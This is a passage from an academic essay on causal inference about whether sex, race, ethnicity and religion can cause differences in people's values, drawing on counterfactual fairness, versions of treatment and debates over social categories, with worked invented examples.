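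Daniel and colleagues call a change that gives people an attribute non-invasive if it would not alter the outcomes of people who already have the attribute. Some ways of making people female would not meet this condition. If a law declared every resident legally female, women would live in a country where nobody had the legal status of a man, and in some places this would change their lives and perhaps their values. If an X chromosome had instead replaced the Y in the sperm that produced a particular boy, nothing would have changed for the girls who had two X chromosomes anyway. With values, we have to imagine such a change for a few people at a time, because a country where every child was born a girl would be very different for women too.

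They use this idea to distinguish genes from body weight. Certain mutations in the gene BRCA1 raise the risk of breast cancer. Imagining that a woman did not inherit one, with her other genes and her surroundings at that moment unchanged, is specific enough. "Had she not been obese" is too vague, because she could have carried less fat around her waist, her hips or both, and the consequences for her health probably differ. By this standard, a different sex chromosome at conception is about as clear as a different version of BRCA1, while "had she been of another race" is much more like the obesity case.

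The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that studies of obesity and death violate consistency, because diet and exercise could bring a person to the same body mass index but leave her with different chances of dying. Pearl disagrees. In his framework, consistency is a theorem about counterfactual statements, so it cannot fail. He says it only seems to fail when people confuse a state, such as being obese, with the means of producing it, for example by treating the side effects of a diet as effects of the weight.

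But Pearl also accepts that body mass index is a coarse stand-in for obesity, which a researcher should ideally describe with a list of factors. The same is true of "M" or "F" in a dataset. If a researcher replaces the letter with a list of factors such as chromosomes, hormone levels and upbringing, each version of being a woman is recorded separately, and Pearl's effects are well defined. With only the letter, she can't use his theorem to find out which of these conditions produced the gap.

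### Total cholesterol

The philosophers Spirtes and Scheines use a hypothetical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* to show how badly a coarse variable can mislead. In the example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it. Each can be low or high. The total is low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are high.

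| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

If a drug raises a patient's total cholesterol from low to medium by raising LDL, her risk goes from 40 to 80 percent, but if it does so by raising HDL, her risk falls to 10 percent. A doctor who knows only that the drug brings the total to medium can't tell whether it will help or harm her.

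An observational study would still produce a single figure. In the example, 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently of each other. Among people with a medium total, about 73 percent therefore have the dangerous combination and 27 percent have the protective one. Their average risk is 0.73 × 80 + 0.27 × 10, or about 61 percent. This average is correct for the group, but nobody in it has a risk of 61 percent, and the figure would change if the proportions of the two combinations changed.

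Spirtes and Scheines think the most informative way to describe the effect of a medium total cholesterol level is to give both possible values, 10 and 80 percent. A researcher could also assign probabilities to the two combinations, or admit that she can't tell. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report only one of the possible values. A randomised trial would do this, because its results wouldn't show how much they depended on the way the trial changed cholesterol.

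The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease at a medium total cholesterol is 30 percent whichever component is high, so how the total became medium doesn't matter for heart disease. It still matters for another disease that depends on HDL alone. The versions of an attribute could likewise matter for one value and not for another.

### Versions of being a woman

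"Had she been a man" can refer to at least five changes. The last column of this table gives possible routes, not established ones.

| What would have been different | What would have stayed the same | How it might affect the importance of power |
|---|---|---|
| Sex chromosomes at conception | Parents, country, birth year | Through everything below |
| Hormones at puberty | Chromosomes, childhood | Temperament |
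| Upbringing by parents and teachers | Chromosomes | Encouragement to compete |
| Legal status | Chromosomes | Rights to own property or hold office |
| Treatment by employers and strangers | Chromosomes, childhood | Rewards for seeking authority |

In *Considering sex and gender in Epidemiology*, Colineaux, Soulier and colleagues (2022) try to separate such pathways by distinguishing sex from gender, which they describe as a complex idea from the social sciences that epidemiologists find hard to measure. Unlike the other changes, the change in chromosomes would usually bring the rest with it. A child who develops a male body will in most societies also be raised, registered and treated as a boy. Chance assigns this whole combination at conception, so the unadjusted gap between men and women measures its overall effect but does not show how much any one part contributes.

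The package also varies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that some parents discourage their daughters from competing, while others raise daughters as they would raise sons. Sons of both kinds of parents rate power at 3.5 on average. If those sons had been daughters, they would have averaged 2.9 with the discouraging parents and 3.3 with the others. So there are two ways for a child to have been a girl instead of a boy, one of which lowers the average rating by 0.6 and the other by 0.2. Now suppose that the two kinds of parents are unevenly spread across two countries.

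| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Women whose parents discouraged competing | 25% | 75% |
| Women's average rating | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Men's average rating | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Reported effect of being male | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Researchers in the two countries would report different effects, although a given upbringing has the same effect in both. If they pooled equal numbers of people from each country, they would report 0.4, which is not the average effect in either kind of family. The weights behind the 0.4 depend on how parents in each country behave and how many people the survey interviewed there, and nobody chose them to suit a question. If the survey had interviewed three times as many people in country B as in country A, the reported effect would have been 0.45.

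The median d of 0.15 that Schwartz and Rubel report is open to the same doubt. If we read it as an effect of sex, it is an effect of the particular mix of girlhoods and boyhoods in their samples.

### When an average over versions is informative

Averages like this can still be useful. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) give the example of surgery in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. Surgeons differ in skill, so "surgery" has as many versions as there are surgeons. A patient who cannot choose her surgeon may care most about the average result across all of them. A health service comparing surgery with radiation may also care most about that average, because the best surgeon can't operate on everybody.

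They write Y(a, k) for a person's outcome if she receives treatment a in version k. The usual methods then estimate

E[Y(1, K₁)] − E[Y(0, K₀)]

where E stands for the average over the population, K₁ is the version of treatment 1 that each person would have received if assigned to it, and K₀ is the same for treatment 0. In words, this compares everyone having the treatment with nobody having it, when each person gets whichever version would have come their way. Researchers can estimate this without knowing who received which version. They do have to adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and its version, such as a health plan that affects whether a patient has surgery and who performs it.

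For some attributes, by contrast, the underlying conditions come first and the category sums them up. VanderWeele and Hernán illustrate this with loneliness in 229 older adults in Chicago. After adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier depressive symptoms and other characteristics, people who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 later scored 2.44 points higher than the others on a scale of depressive symptoms from 0 to 60. If there were no unrecorded confounders, we would expect the same result from a trial with a high-loneliness group and a low-loneliness group, in which each person was given a form of loneliness drawn at random from those found among similar people at that level. Nobody could run this trial, and researchers who don't know what the underlying conditions are will struggle to tell whether they have adjusted for all the common causes.

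Like loneliness, a recorded ethnic group sums up many characteristics, such as ancestry, appearance and language, and each may have its own common causes with a person's values. Recorded sex also sums up several characteristics, but chance determines the chromosomes that usually give rise to them, so common causes are a less serious problem.

For sex, then, the average over versions is informative when the question concerns the same mixture of versions that produced the data. A demographer might ask how the average importance of power in country A would change if the number of boys born for every 100 girls rose from 105 to 115. The share of men would eventually rise from 51.2 to 53.5 percent. With an effect of 0.3, the national average would rise by about 0.007 points, assuming parents kept raising children as before. The demographer can calculate this without knowing anything about the two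 kinds of upbringing.

The average is also safe to use if the versions all have the same effect on the value in question. Otherwise, applying it to a different mixture can give the wrong answer. Someone who applied country A's 0.3 to country B would underestimate the effect there by 0.2. Hernán and VanderWeele discuss this problem in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), using obesity prevention as an example of a treatment that people can carry out in many ways. A government could not use the average to predict what would happen if all parents raised daughters as they raise sons, because that policy would change the mixture itself.

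Even the direction of an average effect can mislead. VanderWeele and Hernán note that a treatment can be better on average than the alternative although a rarely used version of the alternative would be better than the treatment. Suppose that 5 percent of families in country A prepare their daughters to run the family business, and that these daughters rate power at 4.0 while their brothers, like men overall, average 3.5. If the other women still average 3.2, the average for all women is 3.24, and the reported effect of being male is +0.26. In these families, however, being male lowers the rating by half a point.

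Researchers who asked people how their parents had raised them could report a separate effect for each upbringing, and readers in any country could then apply their own weights. The researchers would have to adjust for other differences between the families, such as religion or income, because upbringing, unlike a child's sex, is not determined by chance.

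## What one person would have valued: lessons from counterfactual fairness

Knowing the average effect of sex on a value is not enough to know what a particular woman would have valued as a man. Computer scientists who study discrimination have had to deal with claims about particular people, because a woman who is refused a loan wants to know whether she herself would have got it as a man. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed an influential definition, that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different. A protected attribute is one on which decisions must not discriminate, such as race or sex.

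Writing B for the person's background factors, meaning everything relevant that none of the recorded variables causes, their condition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(B) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a}(B) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the decision, A is the protected attribute and X is whatever else is on record. The subscript A←a′ means we set the attribute to a′ and let everything that depends on it change too. Both sides are conditional on a, the attribute the person actually has. If one side were conditional on a′ instead, it would describe different people, those who actually have a′.

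Ignoring the attribute does not make a decision fair in this sense. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. An insurer who ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race. Taking race into account would let the insurer estimate how aggressive a red car's owner is and base the extra charge on that alone.

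### Computing the counterfactual

The calculation follows three steps from Pearl. We infer the person's background factors from what we know about her, change the attribute, and recompute everything that depends on it.

The same steps work for a value. Let S be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let E be years of schooling, and let V be a rating of benevolence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

E = 12 − S + U

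V = 1 + 0.2E + 0.3S + W

U stands for everything else that affects schooling, and W for everything else that affects the rating. Take a woman with 14 years of schooling who rates benevolence at 5.

1. Infer: 14 = 12 − 1 + U, so U is 3. And 5 = 1 + 2.8 + 0.3 + W, so W is 0.9.
2. Change: set S to 0 and keep U and W as they are.
3. Recompute: E = 12 + 3 = 15, and V = 1 + 3.0 + 0.9 = 4.9.

If she had been a man, she would have had an extra year of schooling and rated benevolence 0.1 lower, which is the total effect of sex on her rating. If we instead hold her schooling at 14 years, her rating as a man would have been 1 + 2.8 + 0.9 = 4.7. The difference between 4.7 and her actual rating is the direct effect of sex, which does not pass through schooling.

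People who write about counterfactual fairness often confuse 4.7 with 4.9. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a fair loan decision as one that would be the same if the applicant's race were different and all other attributes stayed constant, which is the 4.7 reading. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the attribute does not cause, which gives 4.9. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows them. In its example, changing a university applicant's sex can also change her entrance exam score, because she might have faced different barriers.

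Holding everything else constant can also produce very unusual people. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives the example of changing a loan applicant's race but not their postcode in a segregated city, which may create a combination that hardly ever occurs. Men with 14 years of schooling are common, but in the equations above a man with this woman's background would have had 15, so something else would have to make him leave school a year early.

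The infer step uses her schooling as evidence about her background, and her schooling then changes when we change her sex. This use is unusual because statisticians often avoid adjusting for variables that come after the attribute, which may be colliders. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fairness through Causal Awareness* that when an attribute is assigned at conception, every other recorded variable comes after it.

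A matched contrast instead compares her with men who also have 14 years of schooling. Their U is 2, while hers is 3. Suppose ratings of achievement equal 2 + 0.5U, so sex has no effect on them. Women with 14 years of schooling will then rate achievement at 3.5 and men with 14 years at 3.0. The contrast is half a point, even though changing anyone's sex would not have changed their rating. Kusner and colleagues use a similar example to show that comparing people who share the same recorded traits is not the same as asking what would have been different for one person.

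"Counterfactual Fairness" also applies its method to data on 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, to predict first-year grades without letting race or sex affect the prediction. One version assumes that a student's knowledge, which must be inferred, influences school grades, entrance exam scores and first-year grades. Another treats the part of each score that race and sex do not predict as the result of other, unobserved factors. The fair predictions were only slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929 in the first version and 0.918 in the second, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the recorded information. But the two versions rest on different assumptions about what lies behind the scores, and we can't tell from the accuracy of the predictions what any student's grade would have been if they had been of another race.

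### Models that fit the same data

The answer of 4.9 depends entirely on the equations, and we could not confirm them even with perfect data. For the simplest example, let V be 1 if a person considers tradition important and 0 if not, and let W be the result of a fair coin toss for that person, also 1 or 0. In model A, V equals W for everyone. In model B, V equals W for men and 1 − W for women.

| Model | Coin | Value as a man | Value as a woman |
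|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In model A, sex has no effect on whether anyone considers tradition important, while in model B everyone would have held the opposite view had they been the other sex. A survey could not distinguish the two models, because under either one it would find that half of men and half of women consider tradition important. An ideal experiment that assigned sex at random at conception would find the same.

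*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) states the general principle that experiments cannot determine a counterfactual if two models predict the same result for every possible experiment but differ on that counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues accept that assumptions such as their equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable, and treat them as provisional conjectures.

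The same problem arises in medical trials. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) constructs two models of a trial that agree about how a drug works on average. In one, a patient who does better than most at a low dose would also do better than most at a high dose. In the other, the same patient would do worse than most at a high dose. We can construct a second model for the benevolence example too. If W is as likely to be 0.9 as −0.9, and likewise for every other size, we can replace W with −W in the equation for men without changing what any survey or experiment would find. But the woman's rating as a man changes from 4.9 to 1 + 3.0 − 0.9 = 3.1.

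Most people would probably find 4.9 more believable. If W mostly reflects having had a warm and generous family, we would expect it to push sons and daughters in the same direction. But a strict father, for example, might make a daughter more attentive to other people's needs and a son less so. Our preference for 4.9 therefore depends on what we believe W contains, and De Lara is right that the trial or survey itself doesn't settle the choice.

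Researchers could test such a choice if they measured W. In the coin example, they would only have to compare men and women whose coins landed the same way. For real values, they would need to measure whatever else determines a person's answer, and nobody is close to doing that.

Researchers can give a range without measuring W. Suppose that 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women consider power important, and that this difference is entirely an effect of sex. The share of people whose answer would have been different if they had been of the other sex could be anything from 10 to 90 percent. At the low end, 10 percent of people would consider power important only if they were male, and sex would make no difference to the rest. At the high end, 50 percent would consider it important only if they were male, and 40 percent only if they were female. *Causal Inference Through the Structural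 Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) derives a range of this kind for any cause and outcome that each have two possible values.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports ranges for COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. For one group of women with few prior charges, being male instead would have changed the score by between 0.08 and 0.47. For another such group, the change was between −0.06 and 0.31, so even its direction is unknown. The effect of race was exactly zero, but only because the causal graph contained no path from race to the score, so this result depends on the graph being correct.

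### What changes, and what stays the same

The equations so far have treated sex as a variable that can be switched from one value to another. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that we can't evaluate a sentence like "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission" until we say what the category is and which imaginary world we are comparing with ours.

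They distinguish three views of race. On the first, races are biological groups that share features such as skin colour and hair texture, and Nora could have had different features. On the second, there are no races, so there is nothing to change. On the third, which they associate with the philosopher Sally Haslanger, races are groups marked by ancestry and appearance that occupy different positions in a hierarchy of power. They think the purpose of such a category is to fight injustice, and that it arguably can't be varied for one person apart from that purpose. They conclude that counterfactual fairness probably needs the first view, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

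This last step is too quick. If being Latina is partly a matter of how other people treat Nora, we can imagine a world in which they treated her differently from birth. That is a much larger change than editing one entry in a file, but it is a change we can describe. (It would not satisfy those who think that a social category is partly made of the traits it is supposed to cause.)

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They consider it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They say that a variable such as race summarises a complex set of events, and that setting it to another value is shorthand for many more specific changes. Each change might be possible, even if nobody could make them all together. Experimenters already make one of them when they randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives.

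This is a good answer to the charge that the counterfactual could never mean anything. But a shorthand is only as clear as the list it stands for, which their formula doesn't supply. Kasirzadeh and Smart also reject the appeal to perceived race, because people disagree about what they are perceiving. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives the example of a pregnant applicant whom an employer turns down, and asks what happens if we imagine her as a man: "Is she a pregnant man now?"

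With a job application, we can choose to change only what the employer believes about the applicant. But if strangers took a woman for a man for one afternoon, she would hardly come to value benevolence less. A change that could plausibly alter her values would have to last for years, and the longer it lasts, the more we have to specify about the life she would have led.

The other part of the criticism is that it is often unclear which possible worlds are most like ours. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker held that "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if, among the possible worlds where X happens, Y happens in those most like ours. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world destroyed by nuclear war is very unlike ours. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) discusses a case closer to survey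 data, a claim about what would have happened if the speaker had been in a different age group. Whether the claim is true depends on whether we also adjust the speaker's income.

Pearl responds that we can rely on a shared understanding of how the world works to decide what stays the same. In the benevolence example, the equations keep U and W the same and change schooling. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see the social world from different positions and would draw different models. The disagreement is then about what belongs in W. Suppose the woman is religious and this raises her rating. One researcher might treat her faith as part of her background and keep it the same. Another might think that girls in her country become religious partly because people raise them as girls, so she would have been less religious as a man. The two researchers would get different answers while using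 the same definition of similarity.

Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions for researchers to answer before using such a counterfactual, but they do not propose a ban. The questions include what race or gender is, whom the researchers consulted about it, and why it makes sense to keep nearly everything else about a person fixed. Answering them all would give a researcher's claim a definite meaning, but the problem of the coin would remain.

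### Changing the past instead

Some researchers avoid changing a person's race or sex by using backtracking counterfactuals. They keep the causal laws as they are and work out what earlier conditions would have had to be different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives the first general mathematical treatment.

Suppose we ask what would have had to be different for the woman in the example to rate benevolence at 4 instead of 5, given that she is a woman. W could have been −0.1 instead of 0.9, she could have had five fewer years of schooling, or she could have had two and a half fewer years and a W lower by 0.5. All of these fit the equations, so we need to measure how far each is from what actually happened. One way is to square the two changes and add them. If one point of W counts as much as five years of schooling, the mixed answer is the closest.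 If it counts as much as ten years, the closest answer is four fewer years and a W lower by 0.2. Neither weighting is obviously correct, so the problem of similarity comes back in a new form.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) applies this method to discrimination. (Loftus also co-proposed counterfactual fairness.) In its example, an employer hires anyone who is qualified or a member of the majority, so minority applicants have to be qualified and majority applicants do not. We can see that the rule is unfair without imagining that anyone belongs to a different group.

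A similar comparison is possible for values. Suppose that men in some country come to value power if they have either managed other people or grown up in a competitive family, and that women do so only if they have had both experiences. A man who has had neither is one change away from valuing power, while a woman who has had neither is two changes away. We can describe this real difference between the sexes without having to say what a particular woman would have been like as a man.

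The method also drops the assumption, hard to defend for social categories, that we can change how a person comes to belong to a category without disturbing the other causal relationships. But someone still has to decide which conditions could have been different and which of them matter. In one of the simulations by Bynum and colleagues, a job qualification depended partly on circumstances related to the applicant's age. No method of predicting job success passed their test of equal opportunity, not even a random one. Some methods could pass if the qualification was not counted as part of an applicant's opportunity, but whether to count it is a moral question.

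*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains that Lewis's closest worlds, unlike Pearl's interventions, can backtrack, meaning that they can also differ in the causes of whatever we change. This matters particularly for ethnicity. If we keep the ordinary facts of heredity, a child could have had different ancestry only if her parents had been different people, who might also have had another language, religion and income. The child's values might then differ for any of these reasons. Kusner and colleagues face the same difficulty, and suggest that if a person's race is protected and the mother's race is a cause of it, the mother's race should be protected too.

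However, we can't use a backtracking counterfactual to determine whether an attribute causes a value. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give three simple models that have exactly the same backtracking counterfactuals: in one, X causes Y; in another, Y causes X; and in the last, a third factor causes both. "What would she have valued as a man?" is also a question about effects, and the paper cites experiments in which people mostly did not backtrack when asked about the effects of an imagined event, though they tended to when asked what would have caused it.

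### From one person to the average

Claims about averages need much weaker assumptions than claims about one person. In both coin models, the average effect of sex is zero. Replacing W with −W for men changes the woman's answer from 4.9 to 3.1, but being a woman still raises the rating of benevolence by 0.1 on average. Researchers could estimate that 0.1 from the unadjusted gap in a representative survey, without choosing between the models.

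Averages may not be enough for judging discrimination. Kusner and colleagues object that a decision rule could have no average effect while strongly harming half of the people and strongly favouring the other half. They think society should not be satisfied with a guarantee that allows this. But the data can't rule out such a split either, so their stronger guarantee depends on the causal model being right.

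A later dispute shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of claim. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued that counterfactual fairness amounts to little more than demographic parity, the requirement that each group receive a given decision at the same rate. Silva (2024), who helped devise counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that for any predictor that satisfies parity, one can find a causal model that fits the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. In Model B, for example, men and women value tradition at the same rate, yet every one of them would have answered differently as a member of the other sex.

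Research on values rarely needs the stronger claim, since it mostly tries to explain differences between groups. If the median difference of 0.15 that Schwartz and Rubel found is an effect of sex at all, sex could shift everyone's priorities slightly, shift a few people's a great deal, or shift many people's in opposite directions. Researchers could make the average more specific, for instance by restricting it to people whose parents had a certain income and religion before the child was conceived. They would then learn more about people like the woman in the example, but not what she herself would have valued as a man, because sex could have changed the values of everyone with her background even if its average effect among them were zero.

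## Whether a social category causes values or is partly made of them

A cause has to be distinct from its effect. If someone throws a rock at a window, the throw and the breakage are separate events, and either could have happened without the other. August, by contrast, is part of summer in the northern hemisphere rather than a cause of it, so no experiment could measure August's effect on summer. Philosophers call this second relation constitution, in which some facts make up another fact instead of causing it.

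Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give both examples in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They think people confuse the two relations because both can answer a "why" question. If we ask why John is Catholic, one answer is that his parents raised him in the Church, which is a cause. Another is that he believes in the resurrection and goes to Mass, which is what his being Catholic consists of.

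Claims about values can involve the same confusion. Suppose members of an ethnic group care more about tradition than their neighbours do. If respecting the group's customs is part of belonging to it, the claim that membership makes people value tradition is partly true by definition.

The way we define a group can by itself create a large difference in values between members and non-members. Imagine a population in which three coin tosses per person, one for each trait, determine whether that person attends a group's festivals, speaks its language and values tradition. None of these traits affects another. If we count as members everyone who has at least two of them, 75 percent of members value tradition, compared with 25 percent of non-members. If we count only those who speak the language, the gap disappears.

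### The case against switching the category alone

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, uses constitution to attack a common definition of discrimination. Under that definition, an official discriminates against a Black person if he would have treated an otherwise identical white person better. She objects that race is not a trait we could change while leaving the rest of the person unchanged. She does not rely on Holland's objection that nobody can manipulate race, and she accepts that an imagined change can be enough to define a cause.

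Kohler-Hausmann holds a constructivist view of race, in which slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law made certain physical features matter, and race consists of the resulting social relations and meanings. A person's race affects their medical care, neighbourhood and schooling, starting before birth, so "the same person except for race" doesn't describe anyone. She compares imagining such a person to asking how a country would differ if it were Germany instead of Uruguay. A researcher who controlled for history, institutions, language and culture as confounders would have nothing distinctively German left.

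She still thinks race explains things, in the way fragility explains why a wine glass broke when a spoon struck it. Calling the glass fragile refers to the molecular structure that made it breakable. But this example also supports her opponents, because the glass would have survived with a different structure, so the structure made a difference to something that happened later. Similarly, a category made of many parts can have effects, as long as those effects are not among its parts.

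Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct the argument at modularity, an assumption behind causal graphs. Each arrow in a graph stands for a separate mechanism, and modularity means that we could change one mechanism without altering the others. Researchers need this assumption to distinguish direct from indirect effects. In the Berkeley admissions example, they would imagine sending every applicant to the mathematics department and then varying their sex. This presupposes that sex would affect admission in the same way if women applied to mathematics as often as men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the link between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in a university. Without that link, being a woman would mean something different there, and admissions staff might respond to it differently.

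Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use Catholicism to show how strange the modularity assumption can be. If we draw "Catholic" as a cause of going to Sunday Mass and, separately, of believing that the Pope is infallible, modularity implies that every Catholic could attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass, while Catholicism otherwise remained what it is and kept all its other effects. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass and reject the Pope, because their claim is about the category and not about each person in it.

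The difference between changing one person and changing everyone also matters for values. In an earlier invented example, being male raised the importance of power by 0.36 points, including 0.05 through boys' shorter schooling. If one boy stayed at school for an extra half-year, his rating would fall by 0.05, and nobody's idea of boys would change. If a government gave all boys and girls the same schooling, the graph would predict a remaining gap of 0.31. But parents might then start treating sons and daughters more alike in other ways, and the gap might fall to 0.2. Hu raises the same doubt about race in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), asking why race would affect police killings as it does now if Black and white people had equal incomes.

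This is a good reason to distrust direct effects as predictions of large social changes. It is weaker evidence about what gender is made of, because a defender of causal graphs could say that parents' expectations respond to schooling and add a variable for them to the graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also need the claim that these expectations are part of gender itself.

Some statisticians study the effect of changing an observer's perception of a person's race, rather than the race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that this doesn't avoid the problem, because perceiving someone's race changes how the observer understands everything else about them. They discuss a study by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their alleged offences and numbers of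 previous arrests were the same, and concluded that perceived race had little effect. But a clean record may mean something different to a prosecutor who believes that police arrest Black people more often. Similarly, if a Black person and a white person are both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may be surprised only by the white arrestee's presence there.

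Matched contrasts in surveys have a similar problem. In a country where few women study engineering, a female and a male engineer have the same recorded education, but hers is unusual for her sex. Matching them on education therefore introduces another difference between them, and the experience of being unusual might itself affect her values.

### Which attributes the objection reaches

In the later paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also separate the question of what makes someone a member of a category from the question of what kind of category it is. They imagine a society that officially classifies a woman as a witch if she weighs less than a duck. People there associate witches with occult powers, and these beliefs and the way people treat supposed witches make witchhood a social category. Suppose a woman who weighs less than a duck comes to value security highly because her neighbours are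 afraid of her. Her own values had no part in making her a witch, so the claim that her classification changed them is an ordinary causal claim.

The claim that membership in a social category causes a value is circular only if holding the value helps make a person a member. Whether it does depends on the definition of membership.

| Attribute | What makes someone a member | Do the person's own values count? |
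|---|---|---|
| Religion | Present belief and practice | Yes |
| Religion | Baptism in infancy | No |
| Ethnicity | Descent | No |
| Ethnicity | Descent, culture and self-identification | In part |
| Gender | Social position and the bodily features that mark people for it | No |
| Chromosomal sex | Chromosomes | No |
| Birth year | Date of birth | No |

The objection is strongest for religion, because believing, practising Catholics will almost by definition say that religion is important in their lives. In an invented example, 100 people were baptised as Catholics in infancy. Sixty still practise, and 54 of them call religion very important, as do 6 of the 40 who have stopped. The share who call religion very important is therefore 90 percent among practising Catholics and 60 percent among everyone baptised. Only the second figure could be evidence about the effect of baptism, and we would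 still need to compare it with the figure for similar people who were not baptised. Even if we count only believing, practising Catholics, the circularity is limited to values that belong to the faith. The definition does not settle whether they care less than others about novelty and excitement.

Whether ethnicity is partly made of values depends on how membership is defined. Most scholars base membership of an ethnic or racial group on real or presumed descent, which leaves out a person's values. But the philosopher Charles Mills lists seven criteria that people use to identify race, including culture, experience and self-identification, and any of these could involve shared norms. Values might also affect how people are classified. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite an experiment in which participants more often categorised individuals as white when those individuals wore high-status clothing.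 If people who care about status dress accordingly, an interviewer who codes ethnic group by sight may put them in a different group because of their values. The value would then be a cause of the recorded category rather than part of what defines it, but it would distort the comparison just as much.

For gender, the answer depends largely on whether the norms that define it are other people's or the person's own. Sally Haslanger defines a woman as someone whom society systematically subordinates and marks out for this treatment by bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction. This definition covers how others treat her but not what she values. Other people's expectation that women will care for others may be part of gender, but a particular woman can still reject it. The claim that such expectations make women value benevolence more is therefore causal, although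 we can't estimate the effect of gender in this sense while holding the expectations fixed. If being a woman also required endorsing feminine ideals, the claim would become circular again.

The objection does not apply to the total effect of chromosomal sex, because nobody's values are part of their chromosomes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that chromosomes alone are no more a social category than attached earlobes are. They add that attached earlobes would become one if schools started steering children who have them towards the humanities. The modularity problem returns only if we try to isolate a direct effect by subtracting the differences in treatment that chromosomes cause.

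Birth year is also defined without reference to a person's values, but a label such as "the sixties generation" may not be, because people may use it only for those who shared the attitudes of the time.

### Changing a category by changing its parts

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept for the sake of argument that race consists partly of social facts, and argue that it can still be a cause. Their first example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can say it did so because the object was crimson or because it was red. Nobody can change the object from red to blue and leave it crimson, so a single graph with separate variables for colour and shade would violate modularity. But we can draw two separate modular graphs, one in which shade causes pecking and one in which colour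 does.

A rule called an alignment connects the two graphs by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if changing the shade and then translating the result into colours gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. If so, the simpler graph is an abstraction of the more detailed one.

Mossé and colleagues treat race in the same way. The detailed graph contains the components of a person's race, such as ancestry, appearance, name, schooling and social position, and the simpler graph contains race. Changing someone's race means changing enough of these components. Kohler-Hausmann's demand that the person stay the same in every other respect then no longer applies, because some of those respects are what we have to change.

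Causal consistency is a strict condition. A change from red to blue has the same effect on the bird whether it is from crimson to cyan or from scarlet to turquoise, but social categories are seldom so uniform. Mossé and colleagues suggest requiring only that the average effect be very close to almost all of the separate effects. The earlier example of two kinds of upbringing fails even this test, because being a girl lowered the importance of power by 0.6 points with one upbringing and by 0.2 with the other. "Girl" would then be too coarse a category, and we would need one for each kind of upbringing. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether race meets even the looser condition, and regard the question as largely empirical.

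The method also requires that the outcome not be part of the category. This is easy in the hiring experiments that Mossé and colleagues have in mind, because the employer's decision comes too late to have contributed to the applicant's race. Values are harder to separate from the category, because a woman of forty may have respected her group's customs for decades, and on a view like Mills's this may already be part of her ethnicity. One solution is to record her group at, for example, age ten and her values at forty. The culture she belonged to as a child consisted mostly of other people's values, such as those of her parents and neighbours, and these can cause hers without being identical to them.

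Mossé and colleagues also separate two causal questions that a single sentence can hide. Suppose a girl called Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". We could ask whether she would be allowed to watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different norms for children. Similarly, we could ask whether a woman would value benevolence less if she had been a man in her own society, or if her society expected less care from women. The second question does not require us to imagine her as a man, and it is more useful to anyone who wants to change the norms. But any difference in her values would then be an effect of the norms and not of her sex.

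### Effects that let other traits vary

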